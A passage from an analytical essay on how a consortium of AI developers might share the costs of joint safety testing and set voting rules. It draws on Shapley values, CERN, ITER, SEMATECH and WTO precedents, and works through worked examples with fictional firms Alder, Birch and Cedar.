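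Getting the cost figures is a bigger problem. The calculation needs one for every possible team of members, which means seven figures for three members, 63 for six, and 1,023 for ten. Most of these teams have never existed, so somebody has to estimate their costs. The members know the most about their own costs, but they also have a reason to understate them. If Cedar claimed a stand-alone cost of 5 instead of 6, its Shapley share would fall from 4.33 to 4, and its share under the proportional rule would fall from 4.5 to 3.91. Itemized bills reduce this incentive because they depend on costs that the consortium has already paid.

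### When one member needs more testing

In year two Cedar trains a much more capable model, which would cost 16 to test alone. Alder's and Birch's costs have not changed. Suppose the founding agreement fixed the Shapley percentages from year one, which were about 43.5%, 32.4% and 24.1%. The table compares the bills under that agreement with those under other rules.

| Rule in year two | Alder | Birch | Cedar | In the core? |
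|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8.67 | 8.67 | 8.67 | No |
| Year one's percentages | 11.31 | 8.43 | 6.26 | No |
| Proportional to new stand-alone costs | 7.65 | 6.12 | 12.24 | Yes |
| Recomputed Shapley value | 7.17 | 5.67 | 13.17 | Yes |

Under the old percentages, Alder pays 11.31 but could test alone for 10, and Birch pays 8.43 but could test alone for 8. Together they pay 19.74 but could run their own team for 14.

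The fixed percentages fail long before the bill reaches 26. Alder and Birch together owe 75.9% of the bill, so they would pay less as a pair once the total passes 18.44, which is less than 3% above year one's bill. They probably wouldn't leave over such a small saving, since leaving has its own costs, but a modest increase in Cedar's testing is enough to eliminate their gain from staying with Cedar.

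Fixed percentages fail when one member's needs change relative to the others', not when all costs rise in proportion. If every kind of testing doubled in price, every figure in the example would double and the old percentages would still be in the core.

Recomputing the Shapley value solves this problem but triples Cedar's bill. Cedar might also object that its bill rises by 8.83 when the total rises by only 8, while Alder and Birch pay a little less than before. They pay less because they receive part of the saving under the formula, and that saving has grown from 6 to 8, since separate teams would cost 34 in year two. The companies could reasonably settle on the proportional rule, under which Cedar would pay 12.24. Cedar's bill can't go much lower, because Alder and Birch will pay at most 14 of the 26, which leaves at least 12 for Cedar.

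The choice also affects how much testing gets done. With fixed percentages, Cedar pays only 24 cents of each extra dollar the consortium spends on Cedar's model. This is a defect in accounting terms, since Cedar can order tests at its rivals' expense, but it may be partly good for safety. The most capable model is often the one that most needs testing, and if Cedar had to pay the entire increase, it would have a reason to argue that its model needs less.

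How much of such a subsidy Alder and Birch would accept depends on how much they care about Cedar's model. The core is based only on what each company would spend on testing its own model. If Alder and Birch also want to know that Cedar's model is safe, perhaps because an accident would bring strict regulation on all three, they might willingly pay more than 14 million. Under the old percentages, knowing this would have to be worth 5.74 million a year to them, which seems a lot to pay for a competitor's safety work.

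### Charging by revenue

A revenue formula charges more to companies that can afford more, and it doesn't require estimates of what hypothetical teams would cost. American chipmakers used one for SEMATECH, a consortium they set up in 1987 to improve semiconductor manufacturing. According to Tech Monitor, the founders planned to raise $125 million a year from 20 to 30 members, each paying 1% of its annual sales, if the government matched the sum. Sources usually give the adopted rule as 1% of a company's semiconductor sales, with a $1 million minimum and a $15 million maximum. Under that rule, a company with $3 billion in semiconductor sales would pay 0.5% of them, and one with $50 million would pay 2%. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding* with SEMATECH limited public money to half of the research costs.

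*SEMATECH 1987--1997* recounts that the American industry had regained the world lead in chip manufacturing by 1992, and that the board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money. The vote is some evidence that the members thought the dues were worth paying, although the recovery may have had other causes.

Even so, Samsung and LG left I300I, a sister programme, in the late 1990s because of financial difficulties, a vice president at the programme told Semiconductor Digest. The exact dues were secret by then, but a total budget of about $80 million divided by 15 member companies gives an average of about $5.3 million each.

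Revenue in the AI industry changes much faster than it did for chipmakers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to split a joint testing fee by run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, Anthropic would have paid 14%, based on OpenAI's run rate of $6 billion in 2024 and its own of about $1 billion in early 2025. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put OpenAI's just above $40 billion in August, which would raise Anthropic's share to 62%.

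The reported figure for OpenAI then changed twice in two weeks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a run rate of nearly $70 billion in September, which would reduce Anthropic's share of the cost to 48%. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) cited an unnamed person who put the September figure at almost $50 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) gave roughly the same number, also from unnamed people. If OpenAI's figure is $50 billion, Anthropic would pay 57%.

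Reuters attributed the $20 billion gap mainly to an attempt to make OpenAI's numbers comparable with Anthropic's. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* adds that OpenAI told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and that investors applied that growth rate to the $40 billion figure from August. Under either explanation, Anthropic's share of the fee would have moved by about eight percentage points with no change in what either company sold.

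Anthropic's newest revenue figure has a better source, a filing with the American securities regulator. The company reported a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It also warned in the filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*.

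| Figures used | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's part of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rates, early 2025 and 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion | 14% |
| Run rates, July and August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | 62% |
| Run rates, July and September 2026, first report | $65 billion | $70 billion | 48% |
| Run rates, July and September 2026, later report | $65 billion | $50 billion | 57% |
| Run rates, October and September 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | 62% |
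| Actual revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's share of a $10 million fee would have risen from $1.4 million to $6.2 million in about a year and a half, regardless of how much testing its models needed. These numbers are rough because run rates are unaudited projections, most of OpenAI's come from anonymous sources, and the dates for the two companies don't quite match. But no plausible correction would make the formula look stable.

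A founding agreement would also have to define revenue, and that definition could probably take longer to negotiate than the percentage itself. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon, and OpenAI does not. Such sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters. If they also made up half of its $65 billion, and the formula excluded them for both companies, Anthropic's share would drop from 57% to 39%.

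The members could insist on audited annual accounts, but these only show the previous year's revenue. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. If the 2026 fee had been based on the 2025 accounts, Anthropic would have paid only about a quarter of the total, even though it was earning more than OpenAI in 2026.

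Revenue is a poor measure of testing costs, however the members define it. Suppose that in year two of the example, Cedar is a young company with 10% of the three companies' revenue, while Alder has 60%. Cedar would pay 2.6 million even though its model is the most demanding to test, and Alder would pay 15.6 million for testing it could do alone for 10 million.

### Averages, floors and caps

Members can smooth a revenue formula by averaging revenue over several years, as CERN, the particle physics laboratory, has long done with national income. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each state's share on its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. (Net national income is what a country's residents earn, minus the wear on its buildings and machines.) The member states adopt the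 scale of contributions by a two-thirds majority.

The word "average" left open how to weight the three years' incomes, and the choice was surprisingly important. CERN used to multiply the incomes by −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6 and add the results, which amounts to drawing a trend line through the three years and extending it to the year of the bill. CERN presumably wanted to charge states on something close to their current income. But the newest figure, which statisticians are most likely to revise, counted almost double, and CERN converted the result into Swiss francs at the exchange rates of the last few months. Between December 2008 and June 2009, Poland's calculated share fell from 2.85% to 2.20% on almost identical income data because its currency had lost 29% against the franc.

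CERN's *Nouvelles modalités de calcul du barème des contributions des États membres* (2009) compared this old method with a new one, a plain average that uses each year's own exchange rate. Both used the same national incomes, but Britain would pay 13.8% of the budget under the old method and 17.2% under the new one. Its share was higher under the new method because the pound had recently fallen and the plain average still counted the years when it was strong.

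CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017) explains that the Council adopted the plain average in December 2009 for stability. CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) still used the older weights, however. By June 2009, every government could already look up what it would pay under each option. The episode suggests that members should choose a smoothing rule before they know whom it will favour.

No existing CERN member's share moved by more than 2.5 percentage points between the 2011 scale and the *2026 annual contributions*, even though the number of member states grew from 20 to 25. Germany's share went from 19.4% to 20.4%, Britain's from 15.0% to 15.1%, and France's from 15.4% to 13.0%.

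Averaging would do much less for AI companies, because their latest revenue is so much larger than their earlier revenue. Anthropic's mean revenue is $33 billion (from $1 billion and $65 billion) and OpenAI's is $23 billion (from $6 billion and $40 billion), so Anthropic's share would be 59%, compared with 62% without averaging. Averaging the percentages themselves works better. The mean of 14% and 62% is 38%, so Anthropic's bill would still rise, but in steps.

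Floors and caps set the minimum and maximum a member pays, whatever the formula gives. CERN has a floor of 1 million Swiss francs for associate members, and Croatia and Lithuania each pay that amount in 2026. The Convention also lets the states cap any member's percentage of a programme's cost. They can introduce a cap by a two-thirds majority, but any state in the programme can block a later change by voting against it, so a state that benefits from a cap can keep it.

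Members can also limit how fast the total bill grows. CERN's *Proposal for future arrangements for the indexation of Member States’ Contributions* (2009) recommended keeping the yearly adjustment for rising costs between 0% and 2%. According to CERN, its Council approved this range and still uses it, with an adjustment of 0.39% for 2026. Members of an AI consortium would probably find such a narrow range hard to keep to, because the cost of testing can jump when a new capability appears.

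Fee bands are a coarser way to limit changes. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) set fees for an American semiconductor research consortium according to the revenue of each member's parent company. At the lowest of three price levels, the fee was $25,000 for revenue below $5 billion, $50,000 below $25 billion, $100,000 below $50 billion, and $150,000 for anything higher. Under these bands, Anthropic would have paid a third of the two companies' combined fees at the run rates from 2024 and early 2025, and 60% at those from autumn 2026, a much smaller change than from 14% to 62%.

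Bands cause problems at their edges. OpenAI's run rate of almost $50 billion is just below the top band, so a small increase in sales would raise its fee by half. The International Science Council, or ISC (2026), had the opposite problem with dues based on national shares of world output. It proposed lowering the bottom limit of three bands so that members whose shares had shrunk would not drop into cheaper ones. This protected the council's income, but a member could fairly complain that the limits moved just when they would have lowered its dues.

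A cap can also break the agreement it was meant to preserve. If Cedar insisted on a cap of 40% in year two of the example, it would pay 10.4 million. Alder and Birch would have to pay the other 15.6 million, but they could test as a pair for 14 million. A floor causes the same problem if it exceeds what a small member would spend alone.

### Paying in compute and staff

Members of an evaluation consortium may prefer to contribute computing power or engineers instead of money. The largest precedent for payment in kind is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The members fixed their shares at the start, including a change at a stage they could all foresee, when the reactor begins operating. During construction, the European Union, as host, provides 5/11 and each of the others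 1/11. During operation, the European share falls to 34%, the United States and Japan pay 13% each, and the remaining four pay 10% each.

Most contributions to ITER are components, and a presentation by Sauthoff (2003) described how they were valued. The ITER team divided the reactor into 85 packages of work. Laboratories, universities and companies estimated the labour and the rates, and the European, Japanese and Russian parties estimated the costs. The American negotiators then compared each package's official value with what it would cost the United States to make, and considered how much they wanted the work. A package was worth more to them than its official value if it was cheap to build at home or would teach American companies something.

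According to the ITER Organization, the members also created a currency for these credits, the ITER Unit of Account, so that exchange rates and local wages would not change their value. A member that delivers a component receives the agreed credit regardless of what it spent.

For the United States, the difference between credit and cost became very large. *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005) put the cost of what was then a 10% share at $513 million on the project's own costing. The government used estimates from American industry and added a reserve, which raised the figure to $924 million, and expected price rises brought it to $1.122 billion. By 2014 the estimate had more than tripled to $3.915 billion, and the completion date for the American part had moved from 2013 to 2032, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. The American share had meanwhile fallen slightly,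 to about 9% of construction costs, according to GAO, the audit office of the American Congress.

This design protects members from each other's overruns. When an American component runs over budget, American taxpayers pay for it, which gives the United States a reason to control the cost. However, the design also makes the cost of the whole project hard to see. Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* explains that an estimate of €4.6 billion covered only the central organisation and left out the members' components, which make up over 80% of the total. A member therefore cannot check whether its 9% of the credits is close to 9% of the actual cost.

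Payment in kind also leaves the central organisation short of cash unless the agreement requires some. In 2016 the ITER Organization received €284 million in cash and €352 million in kind. In 2023 it received €541 million in cash and €82 million in kind, according to its accounts for that year. The shift probably reflects the move from making parts to assembling them. An AI consortium would need cash from the beginning, since it can't pay a tester's salary in computing time.

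Computing time is hard to value. Suppose Alder offers to pay its 7.83 million in hours on its own machines. It could value those hours at what they cost to run or at the sales it gives up. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, computing that cost Alder 4.6 million would settle its whole bill. Counting lost sales has some merit when machines are scarce, but the rate is an average, and hours in the middle of the night, when customers are asleep, might earn nothing.

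The fairest value for Alder's computing is probably the lowest price at which the consortium could buy it elsewhere, because that is what Alder saves the other members. This fails when Alder won't let its model run on anyone else's machines. No other supplier can then provide the service, so audited cost seems the best available measure. Members should also review the price every year or so, because if computing gets cheaper, a fixed number of hours becomes a smaller contribution even if Alder provides every hour it promised.

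Staff on loan from members raise a similar problem, since two engineers on the same salary may differ greatly in what they can find. The agreement could set a standard credit for each role and let the consortium refuse people who don't meet the role's description. Testers on loan still have careers at the companies that sent them, which could affect how freely they report.

### Free riding

A free rider benefits from the consortium's work without paying for it. If the members publish their tests, a company outside the consortium can use them, whereas the calculations so far have assumed that it gets nothing. Suppose that in year one Cedar could use the published methods to test its own model for 4 instead of 6. That is less than its Shapley share of 4.33, so it would rather stay outside. Alder and Birch would then pay 14 between them, only slightly more than the 13.67 they would pay with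 Cedar as a member. But if all three reason this way, each waits for another to develop the tests, and they end up paying 24 for separate teams.

Keeping the tests secret would remove the temptation to use them without paying, but it would also defeat much of their purpose, since common tests help only if people outside the consortium can use and criticize them. The members can still reserve some benefits for those who pay, such as early warnings, private reports on their own models and a say in what to test next. But every developer benefits from a safer industry, whether or not it pays. If the consortium prevents an accident that would have scared customers away from all developers, the companies outside it gain as much as the members.

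A cautious company might also wait to join until others have paid for the expensive early work. To address this problem, CERN's Convention required states that joined after 1954 to make a special contribution towards equipment the other members had already paid for, and the money reduced those members' contributions. An AI consortium could copy the rule, but a large entry fee would keep out the small developers that have the most trouble paying for their own tests.

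Members can also stop paying. At CERN, a state normally loses its vote once its debts exceed two years' contributions, unless the Council accepts that the cause was beyond its control. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked to pay less, and the Council waived half a million francs of Ukraine's 2022 contribution. The member states covered the gap in proportion to their shares, according to CERN's *Council Resolution Ukraine Contribution 2026*.

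This sum was trivial for CERN's members, but a small consortium is more exposed. Suppose Cedar stopped paying its 13.17 million in year two. If Alder and Birch could stop testing Cedar's model at once, their bill would rise only from 12.83 million to 14 million. If they had already hired the staff and promised to finish the work, they would also have to cover Cedar's 13.17 million. The agreement should therefore let the consortium suspend a member's tests soon after a missed payment, or require payment in advance.

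A member can pay its full share and still free ride by doing less of its own work. The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) discusses a study by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow of research spending at semiconductor companies from 1971 to 1993. They concluded that SEMATECH's members spent less on research, relative to sales, than they would have otherwise. The charitable interpretation is that the companies had stopped duplicating each other's work, which was one reason for joining. But a developer could also cut its own safety tests because it expects the consortium to catch whatever it misses, and spending figures alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

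## When does unanimity protect members, and when does it block testing?

A consortium has to decide which tests to run, what to publish and when to call a model dangerous. Under unanimity, no member has to accept a decision that harms it, but any member can stop a test that all the others want. The protection justifies the risk of blocked tests for a few decisions, mainly those that could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Unanimity is hardest to justify when the member casting the veto built the model that failed the test.

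### Being outvoted and failing to agree

The standard account of this trade-off comes from the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues the group will face. External costs are what this person expects to lose when others make decisions against his or her interests. They fall as the rule requires more votes and reach zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the number of votes required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two. Buchanan and Tullock argue in the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

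The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise especially fast as a voting rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs four votes out of six and one member demands too much for its vote, the others can seek the fourth vote from another member. If it needs all six, they have to meet the demand or drop the proposal.

Suppose a new test costs $1.8 million and is worth $1 million each to Alder, Birch and Cedar. If they split the cost equally, each pays $0.6 million for a net gain of $0.4 million. Under unanimity, Cedar can refuse to approve the test unless Alder and Birch pay for all of it. They might agree, since each would still gain $0.1 million, and Cedar would then get $1 million of the $1.2 million total gain. If two votes were enough, Alder and Birch could adopt the test with equal shares over Cedar's objection.

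This kind of hold-out undermines the common belief that unanimity is the fairer rule. *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017) studied bargaining among players who contribute different amounts of value and found that unanimity can produce more unequal outcomes than majority rule.

Still, a developer has good reasons to want a veto over some decisions. If the other members voted to publish a way around Cedar's safeguards, attackers might use it before Cedar fixed the problem. If they voted to show Cedar's training methods to a rival's engineers, no later payment would make those methods secret again. A developer that can't block such decisions may refuse to join, or join but withhold its most advanced model.

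Buchanan and Tullock proposed different voting rules for different decisions. They expected people to insist on something close to unanimity when a vote could take away their property, and to accept a lower threshold for routine business. They also saw nothing special about a simple majority, since 51% of the votes is hardly better than 49%.

The case for majority voting gets stronger as a consortium grows. If each of n members independently approves a proposal with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them approve is 0.9^n, which falls as n increases.

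| Members | Chance that all approve | Chance that at least two-thirds approve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% (two votes) |
| 6 | 53% | 98% (four votes) |
| 10 | 35% | 99% (seven votes) |

If each of ten members would approve nine proposals in ten, and they decide independently, a unanimity rule blocks about two proposals in three. Even when the members do agree on a test, months of bargaining may delay it until it is too late for the model it was meant to examine.

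Assuming independence leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. First, members often react to the same events. After a serious accident, all six might want a new test, and if they always voted alike, unanimity would pass 90% of proposals. Second, many proposals threaten just one member. If five members each approve with probability 0.99 and the sixth with probability 0.45, the average is still 0.9, but unanimity passes only 43% of proposals. A rule requiring four of six votes would pass more than 99.9% of them.

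In a group of six, requiring six votes instead of five changes the outcome only when five members approve and one objects. If each supporter would gain $1 million, a veto benefits the group as a whole only if the objector would otherwise lose more than $5 million. With ten members, the objector would have to lose more than nine times what each supporter gains. The 0.9 in the table doesn't affect this result. A leaked training method could easily cause a loss that large, but an extra week of routine testing probably couldn't.

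Adding up gains and losses in this way is fair only if each member expects to object about as often as the others. Buchanan and Tullock made a similar assumption and warned that their analysis has little relevance where a dominant group can predict that it will keep its advantage. The developer with the most advanced model can often predict that it will object to new tests more often than the others, so it has a reason to demand a veto or compensation from the start.

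Unanimity can also harm the members who want to act. When Cedar blocks a test, Alder and Birch remain exposed to any danger the test would have revealed. Rae (1975) criticized the ideal of decision by consent partly for this reason, arguing that some vulnerability to the authority of others is unavoidable.

### When votes follow money or capability

Members that pay more may want more votes, but a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index measures that influence using every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a group if the proposal would fail when that member switched to no. The member's power is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the total of these numbers for all members.

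Suppose Alder has 50 votes, Birch has 49 and Cedar has 1, and a proposal needs 51. The winning groups are Alder with Birch, Alder with Cedar, and all three together. A member is critical if the group would lose without it. Alder is critical in all three groups, while Birch and Cedar are each critical only when paired with Alder. By this count, Alder has 60% of the power and the others have 20% each. If votes are proportional to payments, Birch pays 49 times as much as Cedar for the same influence. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* calls these weights famous.

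The number of votes needed for a decision can matter as much as the number each member holds. In the first example of a founding agreement, Alder paid $6 million, Birch $4 million and Cedar $2 million, and each received one vote per million dollars.

| Votes needed, out of 12 | Alder's power | Birch's power | Cedar's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 or 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
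| 11 or 12 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under the three-quarters rule in that example, a proposal needs nine votes. Cedar pays a sixth of the costs but can never change the outcome. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting Games* calls such a member a "dummy".

Small changes in payment can also have large effects on voting power. In year two of the later cost example, Cedar would pay 47% of the bill under proportional shares. Any two companies could then form a majority, so each would have a third of the power. Under the recomputed Shapley value, Cedar would pay less than $1 million more, but its share would rise to 50.7% and it could pass anything by itself, including decisions about the tests of its own model.

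Votes weighted by revenue would be even less stable. If OpenAI and Anthropic had decided by a simple majority of such votes in autumn 2026, the correction to OpenAI's reported run rate would by itself have moved control from OpenAI to Anthropic.

Votes tied to capability have a further defect, because they give the most influence to the developer whose model most needs outside scrutiny.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it doesn't reflect whether two members usually vote together. The related Shapley–Shubik index is based on the order in which members join a winning group, and gives 67%, 17% and 17% for the weights of 50, 49 and 1. Both are still useful for finding weights that don't match members' actual voting power. Banzhaf used his index to argue that the weighted votes on the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, were unfair, according to a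 course text from Moravian University.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Members also have a reason to vote against proposals they currently like. *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) studies negotiations in which each decision stays in force until the members agree to replace it.

Suppose two members, Alder and Cedar, must both agree to add or drop an expensive test of hacking skills. Alder usually thinks the test costs too much, while Cedar usually wants it. After a major cyberattack, both want it, but Alder may still vote no because Cedar could later veto its removal. If the test is already in place and both would like to suspend it in a quiet year, Cedar may refuse because Alder could block its return.

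Each company's caution makes the other more cautious. If Alder expects Cedar to defend the default stubbornly, it expects the default to last longer, so it has more reason to fight over it now. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) gave an example in which two members' preferences conflict 34% of the time but their votes conflict 77% of the time. Solving the draft's equations with the same inputs gives about 86% instead of 77%, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the effect is large either way. In the published paper, they add that members with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they care enough about the future.

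These results suggest that trying to protect tests by making them easy to add and hard to remove can lead to less testing. The draft has an example with two abstract policies, which we can treat as having a test and not having one. Two of three members can add the test, but removing it takes all three. If a simple majority could add or remove it, there would be no test 69% of the time. The lopsided rule would cut this to 55% if everyone voted on current preferences. But the member with the deciding vote on adding the test knows how hard it would be to remove and almost always votes no, so in the long run there is no test 99.96% of the time. The precise number depends on the example's assumptions, including that the same events move everyone's preferences, but a drafter should take the direction of the effect seriously.

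An expiry date makes the default in later votes depend less on how members vote now. If the hacking test lapses after a year unless the members renew it, Alder can support it during an emergency without accepting it forever. But under unanimity, Alder could then end the test by refusing to renew it. Dziuda and Loeper recognize that members may disagree about which default to fix, even if a suitable one would make them better off overall.

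Simple majority voting removes the problem in the model. When members differ only in how much testing they want, the member in the middle decides both whether to add a test and whether to drop it. That member can always reverse its choice later, so it has no reason to vote strategically. Side payments might also help, since Cedar could compensate Alder for keeping the test, but the model does not include them.

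### Will the losing member comply?

A majority vote has little effect if the losing member can ignore it. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003; published 2006), Maggi and Morelli asked when countries will obey a vote that no court can enforce. Their article applies fairly well to developers that can withdraw access to their models.

In the model, the members vote on a joint action, such as a pause in some kind of training, which works only if everyone takes part. Each member receives the same benefit, B. The cost of taking part is below B for some members and above B for others. Each member knows its own cost but not the others', so members learn from the vote who is in favour. Each member then decides whether to take part.

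If the members will never meet again, only unanimity works, because a member whose cost exceeds B has no reason to take part. If they expect to keep working together, refusing could end their cooperation. A member on the losing side therefore complies only if:

cost − B ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × U

Here U is the average benefit a member expects from each future round of cooperation. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the member values the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the member is impatient or expects the arrangement to collapse soon.

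Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to Cedar. If δ is 0.8, the bracket equals 4, and Cedar will obey a vote that costs it up to $12 million. If δ falls to 0.5, perhaps because Cedar expects the consortium to break up, the bracket equals 1 and the limit drops to $3 million.

Maggi and Morelli found that without outside enforcement, the best rule is either the majority that members would choose if a court could enforce it, or unanimity, not a majority in between. Suppose the chosen majority is four votes out of six, but losing members refuse to comply. Raising the requirement to five doesn't help, because a member who is still outvoted would lose as much by complying as before. It also blocks some worthwhile proposals, which makes membership less valuable. Unanimity solves the problem because no member has to act against its own interests.

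Majority rule should therefore be easier for a consortium to sustain when decisions come up often, because a member that walks away loses more future benefits. It should also be easier when members have similar preferences, because they gain more from working together and so have more to lose by defecting. This is surprising, since members who usually agree might seem able to live with unanimity. Payments from winners to losers should help too, though they may tempt a supporter to vote no in the hope of compensation.

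The model also supports using more than one voting rule. The same future benefits are at stake in every vote, but some decisions cost members much more to obey. Cedar might accept losing a vote on a $1 million test but refuse to hand over records worth $50 million to a competitor. For an intermediate range of discount factors, the best arrangement is majority rule for low-stakes decisions and unanimity for high-stakes ones.

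Two of the model's assumptions fit AI testing less well. The first is that every member must take part. Many tests don't require this, so Alder and Birch can test their own models while Cedar stays out. The second is in Maggi and Morelli's extension of the model to such "coalitions of the willing", which assumes that members who stay out receive none of the benefit. This is false if the participants publish their methods.

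The members also start out as equals, and each expects to win and lose about equally often. Maggi and Morelli suggested, without proving it, that if some members had less to lose from a break-up, the best rule might give only them a veto. The later *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) models a similar setting and finds that the best stable rule amounts to weighted voting. A leading developer could use either result to argue for extra votes. The results give some reason to expect that extra votes would keep that developer in the consortium, but they don't show that the outcome would be safe or fair.

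### From GATT to the WTO

World trade is a useful test case because governments changed the voting rule for one type of decision and kept it for another. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), expert panels heard complaints that a government had broken the trade rules. A panel's ruling took effect only if the members accepted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it.

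The World Trade Organization (WTO), which began work in 1995, reversed the default. Its members adopt a ruling automatically unless they all agree to reject it, which the winning government has no reason to do. Lawyers call this reverse consensus. Maggi and Morelli note that new WTO rules still require unanimity.

As a voting rule, reverse consensus is extreme because a single member's support is enough to put a ruling into force. Buchanan and Tullock considered a rule under which any one person could order the whole group to act, and expected it to impose the highest external costs of any rule. Their example was a town in which any resident could have the road outside their house repaired at everyone's expense. Reverse consensus avoids this problem because experts, not members, write the rulings, and they apply rules that the members have already accepted.

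The change fits Maggi and Morelli's account only in part. Governments have long-term interests in trade and can expect to win some disputes, so accepting an occasional defeat may be worthwhile. But even after a ruling is adopted, the losing government can keep its policy and accept trade retaliation instead, so the WTO never had to make every member comply. Governments also changed many other trade rules at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of this change.

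Governments could still block rulings indirectly, because the WTO appointed judges to its appeals court by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear an appeal. A losing government could then leave a ruling unresolved by appealing to a court that could not hear the case. An AI consortium that adopts reverse consensus should therefore check whether a developer could get the same result by blocking the appointment of evaluators or their funding.

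### A developer's vote on its own results

Suppose Cedar, an AI developer, belongs to a consortium of six, and its new model fails a safety test. If publishing the result requires unanimity, Cedar can keep it secret by voting no. If publishing requires four votes, Cedar needs two other members to vote with it, and it may find them among developers that expect to want the same favour one day.

The obvious remedy is recusal, where a member with a direct interest in a decision doesn't vote on it. This works only if the agreement also lowers the number of votes required. If publication still needs four yes votes, Cedar's absence has the same effect as a no vote. If each of the other five members approves with probability 0.9, as before, at least four approve 92% of the time and at least three approve 99% of the time. The agreement should therefore require a majority of the members entitled to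 vote on the decision.

Recusing Cedar removes its conflict of interest, but its competitors still have one because Cedar's embarrassment may help them win customers. In a consortium of three, Alder and Birch would decide alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose making all conflicted members passive, which would exclude Alder and Birch too and leave the decision to independent evaluators. A developer might then try to pack the vote with friendly evaluators.

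Reverse consensus seems better suited to this decision. The evaluators would write the finding, and the consortium would publish it after 60 days unless every member entitled to vote agreed to withhold it. Cedar could use the 60 days to correct mistakes and repair the fault. It could also ask a neutral reviewer to remove trade secrets and any instructions that would help an attacker. This would strongly protect those details without letting Cedar veto the disclosure that its model had failed.

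A consortium that already holds the results can publish them without Cedar's help, but it can't make Cedar submit its next model. If membership is worth $12 million to Cedar over the long run and it expects a bad report to cost $50 million in sales, it will probably leave or refuse to join. Reverse consensus can work only if a developer would lose more by staying out than by joining, for instance because large customers refuse to buy untested models. Until then, a voluntary consortium may have to give developers more control over publication than is good for the public.

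### Choosing a rule for each decision

Unlike the other votes, a vote on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold should depend on the facts rather than on what the members want. Suppose five evaluators judge independently, and each flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time.

| Votes needed to declare danger | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged |
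|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 41% |
| Two of five | 99% | 8% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 33% | 0.001% |

A unanimity rule would miss two in three dangerous models, while a one-vote rule would catch nearly all of them but stop work on many safe ones. The consortium could let two votes start a short pause and three votes extend it after further tests. These figures are optimistic because evaluators who use similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so a third vote adds less information than it appears to.

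The budget needs a majority rule because requiring everyone's consent would give a single member too much leverage. If spending stopped whenever members failed to agree, the member that needed testing least could threaten to shut the consortium down. If last year's budget continued instead, a member that liked it could block any increase. A default budget that follows the price of testing would reduce both problems. Members would still want a limit on how much a majority can raise their bills, so that no member pays more than its stand-alone cost. Changes to the cost shares fall under the amendment rule.

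The rules below would suit a consortium of six members with a panel of five independent evaluators. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Decision | Rule | Default if the vote fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a test | Four of six members; the tested developer must also consent to any new access to its secrets | No new test; an existing test lapses after a year unless four members renew it | A developer may call ordinary information secret |
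| Releasing results | Evaluators write the finding; only a unanimous vote of the other five members can withhold it | Publication after 60 days, without trade secrets or instructions for attackers | The developer may refuse to submit its next model |
| Setting the budget | Four of six members, plus the consent of any member whose bill would rise above an agreed limit | Last year's budget, adjusted for the price of testing | A sudden new danger may require more money than the limit allows |
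| Declaring a danger threshold crossed | Two of five evaluators can start a 14-day pause; three can extend it | The pause ends after 14 days | Evaluators may share the same blind spots |

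## Can a fixed bargain stay fair as capability and bargaining power change?

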